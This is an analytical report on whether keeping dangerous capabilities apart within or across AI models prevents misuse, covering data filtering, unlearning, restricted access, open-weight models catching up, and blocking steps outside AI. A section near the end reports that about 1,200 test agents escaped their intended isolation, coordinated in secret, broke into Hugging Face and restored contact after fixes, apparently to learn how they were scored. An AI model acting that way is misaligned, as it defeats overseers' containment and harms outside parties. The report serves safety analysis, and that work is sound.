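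The reply is right about some of the cases. The Chinese monitoring contractor processed 15 to 30 or more articles a day, which one or two people could read. Anthropic also describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that had several teams of analysts before it had an AI assistant. A single office now uses the assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Mali's government could probably have bought a commercial surveillance system, although it might have cost far more than a consultant with an AI subscription.

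That argument is much less convincing for the Grok images. Anyone skilled with photo-editing software could have faked one such picture years ago, but if each took half an hour by hand, 3 million would take 1.5 million hours, or about 17,000 people working eight hours a day for the 11 days in question. Nobody would have organised that, and most of the users would not have paid for even one picture. When a harm consists of very many small acts, lowering the price of each act far enough can cause nearly all of the harm.

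Cost can also determine what a particular user can do. Suppose that monitoring a region takes 50 analysts at 20,000 dollars a year each. A national ministry can afford the million dollars, but a local police bureau with 100,000 dollars to spend cannot. If AI reduces the cost to 50,000 dollars, the ministry saves money and the bureau can now afford a surveillance programme. So the reply holds only for users who could have afforded the whole job without AI.

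Even a group with enough money may struggle to hire and keep experts, because people can refuse the work, report it or leave. An illegal weapons group cannot advertise for guidance engineers, and each new recruit is another person who might talk. A sympathetic government might lend the group engineers, in which case the reply would hold again. AI matters more to a group that lacks such support or is in a hurry.

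## Whether capabilities can be separated inside AI models

Separating capabilities can protect only against people who lack at least two of the capabilities they need, and only if developers can build a model that has one capability without the others (premise 2). Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that nobody had yet managed to remove dangerous capabilities from a model. Later experiments suggest that developers can keep some kinds of factual knowledge out of a model, but that skills such as hacking are much harder to keep out.

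### Four ways to withhold a capability

A language model learns in two main phases. In pretraining, it gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of examples and practice tasks to teach it to follow instructions, write working programs or refuse certain requests.

Developers can leave material out of the training data in either phase (data filtering). They can train the finished model further to make it forget something (unlearning), or train a model on a single subject from the start. They can also leave the model as it is and restrict who may use it.

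| Method | What it changes in the model | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The model never learns from the missing material | General skills, and the ability to use the material if someone supplies it |
| Unlearning | The model stops showing what it has learned | Often much of the underlying knowledge |
| Narrow training | The model learns one subject | Full ability in that subject |
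| Restricted access | Nothing | The whole capability, for anyone who gets access |

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a different kind of safeguard, because the model keeps the capabilities it refuses to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, notes that safety behaviour taught in post-training can be fragile, which is one reason researchers turned to filtering.

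Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, as a differential access programme. It gives access to a few large technology companies and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, more than 40 other organisations, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software before similar models become widely available. The programme limits who can use the model but does not separate the capabilities inside it, and it works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

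### Filtering biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, with the same design but different data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers first searched the documents for terms typical of research that could also help someone make a biological weapon.

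The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small model to review the flagged documents in the final phase and restore the harmless ones, so it removed only about 5 percent of the documents in that phase. Filtering used less than one percent as much computing power as training.

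To measure the effect, the researchers used an existing set of questions about harmless facts related to dangerous work. Many were easy to guess. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for chance. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that did not show the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above chance.

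The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense unrelated to biology. Premise 2 depends on this result, since a developer gains little from removing one capability if the rest of the model gets worse. But the result does not show that the models were still useful to biologists, because a filter that drops a document for containing two suspicious terms will also drop some ordinary medical text.

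Filtering also held up longer than earlier safeguards when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The researchers note that 10,000 steps is still not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think collecting good text would be harder. The harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, which would deter many individuals but not a state.

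These models were small by current standards, and the unfiltered one had only just reached 50 percent on the standard version of the biology test when the researchers stopped training it. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from what it knows about related subjects. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. That study filtered medical content out of the training data by individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both results could hold for much larger models, but neither study tested one.

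Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied to it later, and this limit matters more for separation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, even though they had never learned the facts in it. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore regain much of what the filter took away, at least where the information is easy to find.

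In that situation, the researchers note, the model might provide little uplift because the user could have found and read the same information. This seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a problem that requires combining fifty papers, where a model that reads quickly and reasons well could help a great deal.

The same limit could be useful to a developer that runs the model on its own computers. The developer could train one filtered model for everybody and keep the sensitive material in a separate database that only trusted scientists can connect to. This is close to ideal architectural separation, because the reasoning and the dangerous knowledge are kept apart and a person decides who may have both.

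### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to filter training data before they train a model, but they may learn that a capability is dangerous only after an expensive training run. Unlearning is meant to remove such a capability from the trained model. Typically, the developer chooses some text for the model to forget and some for it to retain, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and still does well on the second.

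A model can do badly on a test of knowledge it still has. According to O'Brien and colleagues, further training can usually undo the existing methods within a few hundred steps. They cite research suggesting that these methods tend to change a model only superficially, leaving its abilities in place. In their own experiments, even harmless customisation, such as a company might do before deploying a model, quickly weakened safeguards added after training but had no effect on filtering.

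Tests can also overstate how well unlearning works. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that information which seems to be gone when a model is asked a single question can often be recovered in a longer exchange. Stronger unlearning reduced this, but mostly by making the model's behaviour more rigid.

Damage to useful knowledge is also easy to miss. Researchers normally check what a model has retained by asking about subjects far from the unlearned one. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can do well on such a check after losing safe knowledge close to the dangerous kind. For instance, a model that has unlearned a family of poisons might still answer questions about history and law correctly but give bad advice about pesticides.

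Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* and extend the question from models to whole systems. An AI system may include a memory, a searchable store of documents, tools and other agents, and the developer may keep updating the model. They conclude that testing the model alone is not enough to establish that something has gone from all of these and will not come back with the next update.

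Still, unlearning can add to filtering. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, one method applied after training made filtered models much worse at using dangerous information supplied to them, which filtering alone could not do. No combination they tried withstood every attack. Teaching models false information about the dangerous subject had no clear benefit in the same experiments. It often raised filtered models' scores on questions about the subject, possibly because the false documents still taught them to recognise how such questions work.

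### Filtering out hacking: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI filtered training data to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the most capable available. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot cannot control who uses it or take it back, so any lasting limit has to be in the weights.

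*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which could matter in a long attack. If an attack needed five such tasks in a row, and success on each was independent of the others, the unfiltered version would complete it 61 percent of the time and the released version 35 percent.

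But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, the model it replaced. After three months of ordinary progress, the unfiltered version scored 57 points higher than K3, and filtering removed less than 10 of those points. About five sixths of the improvement remained, even though Moonshot had tried to leave out the material most directly related to hacking.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid raising the limit of what freely available models can do in cyberattacks. By its own figures it succeeded, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7 percent, and was already available to anyone who wanted to use it for hacking.

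Filtering from the start might have had a larger effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered every phase of training. The test may also have been too easy to show the full effect. If the missing material matters mainly for the hardest attacks, a test on which the unfiltered model scores 90.5 percent would include few tasks that reveal the difference.

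The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another model whose developer left operational material on cyberattacks out of the training data and also trained the model to refuse certain requests. On 50 security challenges from Irregular, the developer judged the model's remaining ability "competent but clearly bounded". Without an unfiltered version for comparison, this result can't show whether the missing data or some other weakness limited the model's ability.

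### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

The biology experiments and the Kimi result probably differ partly because the experiments concerned facts and the Kimi result concerned a skill. A model can learn the name of a village's first mayor only from a document that mentions it, and few documents do. If the developer removes them, even a very intelligent model won't know the name. But someone who learned arithmetic from a library with every page about finding mistakes removed would still notice that seven times eight is not 54.

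A model's hacking ability is hard to separate from its programming ability. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing the program, and a model gets that understanding from ordinary code. A developer who removed it would also remove much of what makes the model good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering training data to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies, such as using abusive language or trying to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were less safe, perhaps because a model has to recognise such text to avoid producing it. Programming skill comes from a large part of the training data, as tendencies do, although it is neither a fact nor a tendency.

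Biology requires skills as well as knowledge. The questions in the filtering experiments tested recall, but a novice in a laboratory also needs help working out why something has gone wrong. Jia and colleagues say this kind of judgment is among the slowest things for a person to learn. A filtered model that reasons well about experiments in general might still provide some of that judgment, but the published tests of filtering do not measure whether it does.

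### The origin of Mythos Preview's hacking skill

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill is the best-known example of a dangerous skill arising from general ability. Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. The model was much better at hacking than earlier models, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access.

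If this is typical, a developer cannot prevent a model from learning to hack simply by not teaching it to. But this explanation comes from the company that built the model, and confirming it would take an experiment. Even without security exercises, a model trained on much of the public internet has been trained on a great deal of text about computer security, which may have contributed to its hacking ability. The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence on this point, although it too left the original pretraining in place.

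Some evidence suggests that coding and hacking abilities are separable. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that further training on coding does not reliably make models better at security challenges. The effect ranged from a substantial loss to a clear gain depending on the training data, and the gains came when the data taught the reasoning that security work requires. Kimi K3 is another example, as it was well behind the leading American models at attacking networks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the gap. A model trained this way might well miss skills that those outputs rarely display.

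A developer could deliberately separate capabilities by training a new model on a stronger model's answers about permitted subjects only. O'Brien and colleagues cite such an experiment, which durably suppressed unwanted capabilities, but its models had at most 500 million parameters. The Kimi models suggest that a gap between capabilities can close quickly. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro jointly on hundreds of kinds of task and says that the model improved in all of them. The unfiltered version of K3's successor came only three months after K3 and scored nearly three times as high on Moonshot's hacking test.

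So hacking skill seems to follow from the broad improvement that every leading developer is pursuing, though not from every improvement in coding. The link to broad improvement matters more for a safety argument, because a developer can sometimes produce a model that is good at programming but mediocre at hacking, but has little reason to expect the next version to stay that way.

### Narrow models and protein design

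Narrow models are the clearest proof that some separation is possible. A model trained only on protein sequences can propose a new protein but cannot write a persuasive email or break into a network. Separating capabilities by training a narrow model is easy, but it is much harder to build a model that does nearly everything well except one thing.

Even narrow models can depend on general ones. OpenAI built an earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, from a smaller version of its general-purpose GPT-4o. This let it make use of that model's earlier training before training it further, mostly on proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that general-purpose models could now do some of this specialised work themselves.

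OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, describes models that design proteins using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five chosen targets. The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) showed signs of attaching, including at least one for each target. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), which adds that the original paper on a leading specialised model reported 19 percent.

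The two rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. If both rates held for the same targets, and designs succeeded or failed independently, a laboratory would have to test about 26 of GPT-6.2's designs to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 15 from the specialised model. The extra tests would be a minor inconvenience for a drug company that can test hundreds of designs.

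GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the sequences of building blocks that would fold into them and chose which candidates to test. The 10.9 percent is therefore the success rate of a general model and several narrow ones working together. OpenAI had no difficulty combining these models, so the result is not good evidence that a division of labour remains.

In a second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for one type of antibody, 128 still attached to their targets, as did 179 of 272 for another. These rates of 70 and 66 percent are far higher than 10.9 percent, but the models were changing antibodies that already worked. In a computer test of design around a required structure, 凤凰网 reports that 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the main criteria, compared with 27.8 percent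 for the specialised model and slightly less for GPT-6.2. Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed this result.

This evidence doesn't prove that protein design follows from general reasoning in the way hacking may follow from programming. GPT-6 has presumably read a lot of biochemistry, and a version trained without it might fail at protein design. Researchers could settle this by repeating the experiment that O'Brien and colleagues ran with dangerous facts, using a much larger model and a test of design.

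A general model may also be able to make up for a missing skill by using a narrow model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced published AI tools for biology and carried out protein-design work from start to finish. If a general model can rebuild a specialised one from its published description, keeping the two in separate products protects much less than it seems to.

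### The dispute over designed viruses

Genome models are narrow models that learn from DNA the way language models learn from text. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using them to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Their paper, *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, presents this as the first time anyone had designed whole working genomes with AI.

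Whether the viruses were new depends on the definition of "new". The researchers based them all on one very well studied natural virus and had trained the models further on its relatives. One of the 16 differed from every known virus by about 7 percent of its genome, enough to make it a new species under some conventions. Supporters also point out that the designs included combinations of changes that people probably wouldn't have chosen. Craig Venter, a geneticist who had built genomes in the laboratory years earlier, thought the method looked like a faster form of trial and error.

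For premise 2, the division of work matters more than the label. The models proposed sequences, while people chose the natural virus to start from, decided what counted as a promising design, and did the laboratory work. A genome model cannot do those other tasks on its own, so the capabilities in this case were split between the models and people. The models' developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the original training data, an example of filtering a narrow model's training data.

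The capabilities are less separable once a general model can select a starting point and screen candidates. Both tasks are mostly reading and reasoning, which general models already do well. The laboratory work would still have to be done.

### Knowledge without planning or action

Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic AI, which depends on separating understanding the world from acting in it. Filtering the training data is unlikely to achieve this, because pursuing goals is more like a tendency than a fact, and nearly everything people write describes somebody pursuing something. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the training objective instead.

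Suppose this works and the model has no goals at all. It can still answer questions of the form "How likely is this result if someone takes this action?" A user can write a short program that asks the question about every available action, carries out the one with the best answer, observes what happens and asks again. If G is the user's goal and s the present situation, the program picks the action a that makes

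P(G | a, s)

as large as possible. The program contains almost no intelligence, but together with the model it pursues a goal.

Planning far ahead this way is hard because ten options at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ possible plans, too many to ask about one by one. Choosing one step at a time takes only 200 questions, but the value of a first step depends on how well someone chooses the later ones. A model can estimate that value only if it can predict what a competent planner would do. A very good model of the world probably could, since the world includes competent planners. If so, it already contains the knowledge needed for planning, even though it never plans.

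Experience with language models supports a more limited form of separation. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists published programs that ran GPT-4 in a loop of this kind, with mostly disappointing results, because the model lost track of its plans and repeated its mistakes. Later models do much better, partly because developers trained them on long tasks that involve using tools. Acting over a long period therefore seems to be a skill that models learn in training, and a developer could leave that training out. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview lists training in autonomy among the sources of the model's hacking skill, so a model without that training might be a weaker hacker as well as a weaker agent.

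It is unclear how long the weakness would last. Better general reasoning might make up for the missing practice in using tools over many steps, and anyone with access to the weights could train the model to do this themselves. Such training is now a common part of post-training, unlike collecting dangerous biological text, so an outsider would have plenty of harmless material.

The proposal keeps most of its value against the danger it was designed for, an AI that acquires goals its developers did not intend. A model that only answers questions does not start the loop by itself. The protection against a person who wants to cause harm depends on who runs the model. A developer that keeps the weights can use the model as a guardrail on its own answers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the guardrail out.

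## Where an attacker can get a missing capability

Users of a model that lacks a dangerous capability may be able to get that capability elsewhere. Premise 3, that nobody can, is therefore false as stated. The dating network combined models from several companies, and the Malian surveillance platform ran on other models after Anthropic banned its builder. A weaker version of the premise could still be true if getting the missing capability takes so much money, time or risk that many attackers give up.

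An attacker who lacks a capability can learn the skill, recruit someone who has it, pay a criminal service, use ordinary software or another company's AI, or download a model and run it themselves.

### People and criminal services

Learning a skill costs little money but can take a long time. Jia and colleagues estimate that laboratory skills take from days to years to learn, and somebody working in secret has few people to ask. Computer skills are easier to practise alone, and AI now does much of what a beginner would otherwise have to learn. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations and used AI to search security products for unknown flaws. Two of its members were undergraduates but hardly novices, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

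Recruiting is quicker if the skill is common. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in December 2023 that an international operation had identified 10,759 people who moved money for criminals and 474 people who recruited them, or about 23 for each recruiter. Recruiting people with rare skills is harder because there may be only a few hundred suitable specialists, and most of them would refuse. Each recruit might also go to the police. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten recruits will is about 40 percent.

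An attacker who lacks only one of the following capabilities can avoid much of this by paying a criminal service, and can have it the same day. In April 2024, Europol announced that police had disrupted a service with about 10,000 users that rented out fake websites for stealing people's details, at an average of $249 a month. In May 2025, Europol described services that would knock a website offline for as little as €10. In October 2025, police closed a service that rented out phone numbers registered in more than 80 countries. Its customers had used them to open an estimated 49 million online accounts.

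Such markets mainly sell what many criminals want, and their customers risk being identified by police or cheated by sellers. Police arrested 37 people when they disrupted the fake-website service, and London's Metropolitan Police messaged 800 of the service's users to say that it knew who they were. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

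A buyer of the most dangerous goods has few sellers to choose from and cannot easily tell a real one from a police officer. In 2015, a British court jailed a Liverpool man for eight years for trying to buy a deadly toxin online from a seller who was an undercover FBI agent.

### Ordinary software and other companies' models

Ordinary software is often free and takes minutes to install, so it belongs in O (what the user can get from outside) for nearly everyone. A database program can sort stolen records without a language model. Using such software used to require someone who knew which program to choose and how to operate it, but AI agents can now do much of that work. If a developer leaves a skill out of an agent but lets the agent run other programs, one of those programs may supply the missing skill.

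Another company's model usually costs no more than a subscription. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. For example, the unauthorised service that life scientists used sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Some attackers steal their access instead. One politically motivated person attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month. All the AI access this attacker used was stolen from paying customers, so the attacker paid nothing for it and the activity appeared under the customers' names.

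Restricted models have been harder to get. Anthropic also describes a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, but all failed. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. This is some evidence that a developer can keep a capability scarce by restricting access, but it is limited because Anthropic can report only what it detects, and many of these attackers may have been satisfied with the models they had.

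### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Restricting access to a model withholds its capabilities from attackers only until someone releases an equally capable model that anybody can download. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is therefore a rough limit on how long a withheld capability stays scarce.

Estimates of the gap differ. *Open-weight models* collects the research group Epoch AI's findings on general ability since early 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. AISI measured hacking ability separately from general ability, and so did Barry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, compares tests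 with public questions to tests with private ones.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
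| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The most recent figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models may do better on public tests because their developers have trained on similar questions. If so, the longer gap on private tests is more accurate. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. But AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed.

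For example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also has strong cyber abilities. Its safeguards failed in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests. In the five months between, organisations with access to Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, so the restriction gave defenders a useful but short head start.

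Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American government's CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.3 was still much less reliable than Mythos Preview at complete attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model.

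AISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.3's predecessor, which was four months behind on single tasks but nearly seven months behind on the 32-step range. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than single tasks. If the difference is real, open-weight models can carry out the stages of an attack a few months before they can connect them.

Price is a minor obstacle. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on the range costs $46 with GLM-5.3's predecessor and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. An attempt with the closed models costs about $85. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. The largest models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

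OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed models on hacking, one of them will match Astra in about March or April 2027. This forecast is rough, because the gap could change. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026, and it warns against applying its figures to other capabilities.

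### Whether safety can be a property of a model

If people can combine a model with so many other things, it may make little sense to call the model itself safe or unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, mainly because a model usually lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A fraudulent email, for example, may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model is never shown, so the only way to guarantee that it refuses to write such emails is to have it refuse to write any emails.

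They say the same of biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary science. They also say it of propaganda, because a model that wrote only true statements could still help a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards. They cite social media research that found true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

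This is a serious problem for architectural separation, because a developer would normally check that each system is safe by itself. The general condition leads to the same conclusion, because it depends on what the user already has and what they can get elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Child abuse images are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think a developer can reasonably have a model refuse all nudity, because users lose much less than they would if it refused to write any emails.

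They also accept that closed models may have a safety advantage, since the developer can review hundreds of requests from one account and identify misuse that no single request reveals. That advantage comes from how the developer releases the model, and it disappears once people run it on their own computers.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right. The argument that a model lacks context applies to a model that has a capability and must decide when to use it. It is much weaker against leaving the capability out, because a model that cannot write working software will not write any for an attacker, whatever the context. Leaving the capability out limits what the model can add, but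 whether this prevents the harm depends on the attacker's alternatives.

Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. In early 2024, it said that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. It also called for tests that would give early warning of AI that could automate a complex attack from start to finish. AI systems have since automated such attacks, and GLM-5.3 makes the claim about open models much harder to defend.

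### The Hugging Face break-in

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to AI that pursues the wrong goal. In those cases, separation has to stop the AI systems themselves from combining their work. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents combined their work and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They sent the first message on their main channel on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

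Separate systems therefore connected with each other even though no person was trying to connect them. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had already discovered agents cooperating without permission weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents restored contact within days.

The incident is a better test of isolation than of splitting up capabilities. The agents were many copies of a few OpenAI models, all with considerable hacking skill, so they had less to gain from each other than a group of narrow specialists would, but METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part. METR relied heavily on AI, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the records, and its data leave out a small part of the activity. Neither problem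 seems large enough to cast doubt on the main finding.

A developer might isolate agents better than OpenAI did. But a developer whose safety case depends on separation has to show that the agents can't break through it, which is harder if they are good at hacking. Detection offers some hope, because the messages averaged nearly 60 per participating agent, and a developer who knew where to look could have noticed them.

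### What it costs to join the pieces

Even if an attacker can get a missing capability, they can still fail to recognise what is missing, to judge whether what a seller or a model supplied works, or to combine it with their other capabilities.

Suppose a plan lacks three capabilities, and the attacker has to get each from a different source. A beginner who has a 0.5 chance of obtaining each one and making it work will assemble all three about 12 percent of the time. A practised group with a 0.9 chance at each will do so 73 percent of the time. If a single system would otherwise have supplied all three without fail, separation prevents seven out of eight of the beginner's attempts but only about a quarter of the group's. (An AI that connects the stages for the beginner would remove much of this difference.)

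Separation could therefore be worth having even though it fails against capable attackers. In the cybercrime model by Anterola and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the harm that public access to Mythos Preview would add comes from simple attacks by less skilled people. Stopping many of them could prevent much of that harm. Separation would do less to prevent a single incident that causes a billion-dollar loss, which more often takes a capable group, and it would not stop people who need only one capability.

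There is little direct evidence on how many beginners would give up. The politically motivated attacker in Anthropic's report, apparently working alone, got access to AI, attacked several organisations and took about 140,000 records from one of them. But Anthropic selected that case because it was notable. People who tried something similar and got stuck would rarely appear in a report on misuse.

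How much protection delay gives also depends on the harm. While an intruder looks for a missing skill, the victim may fix the flaw that the attack depended on. A fraudster who loses a month can contact the same people later. Someone planning a biological attack may be willing to wait for years, so delay alone offers little protection. But each attempt to buy materials or find a helper could make someone suspicious.

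## Breaking a harm pathway outside the AI model

An attacker can often replace a missing AI capability with another model, but no model can supply a company's approval of a payment or a supplier's willingness to ship DNA. If a pathway needs such a step, blocking that step stops the harm no matter how capable the AI is. Premise 1 can therefore be useful even where developers cannot separate the capabilities inside a model.

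In the general condition, an AI developer controls only S, what its own system provides, but other organisations can change the rest. A DNA supplier that refuses dangerous orders shrinks O, what an attacker can get from outside. A company that requires a second person to approve payments adds another capability to every set that would complete the fraud. The blocked step should belong to every set, like capability A in the example with letters.

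### The Misuse Chain

An early statement of this idea is Anderljung and Hazell's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). In their "Misuse Chain", someone with the necessary capabilities misuses AI, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Defenders can restrict the capabilities, limit the harm or punish those responsible. Some of these capabilities have nothing to do with AI. For example, a propagandist needs social media accounts that look authentic, so a platform could check users' identities or charge them a small fee. For toxins designed with AI, Anderljung and Hazell think controls on making the toxin probably matter more than controls on the AI.

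They are wary of restricting capabilities in general, because a restriction imposed long before any harm occurs tends to hinder legitimate users too. The case for a restriction is stronger when later interventions do not work well enough, when the potential harm is large, and when the restriction hardly affects legitimate use.

They also propose a rough calculation that multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The second is the share of misuse that the restriction stops divided by the share of legitimate use it stops. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it removes in benefits.

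Suppose a tool has 10,000 legitimate uses for every misuse, and an average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. A filter that stops 80 percent of misuses and 2 percent of legitimate uses would then prevent 4 times as much harm as the good it blocks, so it is worth having. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI detector that flagged 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of other text. A misuse filter with those error rates would do more harm than good, because it would prevent only about 0.29 times as much harm as the good it blocks.

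A block outside the model can do well on this test when few honest people need what it withholds. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to order the DNA of a dangerous virus, for example, but stopping an AI from writing emails would withhold something almost everyone has a reason to use.

### A second approval for payments

Under dual approval, a company releases a large payment only after two authorised people approve it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege to money, and it blocks the step at which the fraudster gets paid. The employee deceived in the Arup case could send the money without a second person's approval.

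Fraudsters can't easily replace this step because the authority to release the money belongs to the company. They can rent websites and phone numbers, but they can't buy a place on a firm's list of approvers, so they usually have to deceive the second approver as well or find a dishonest one.

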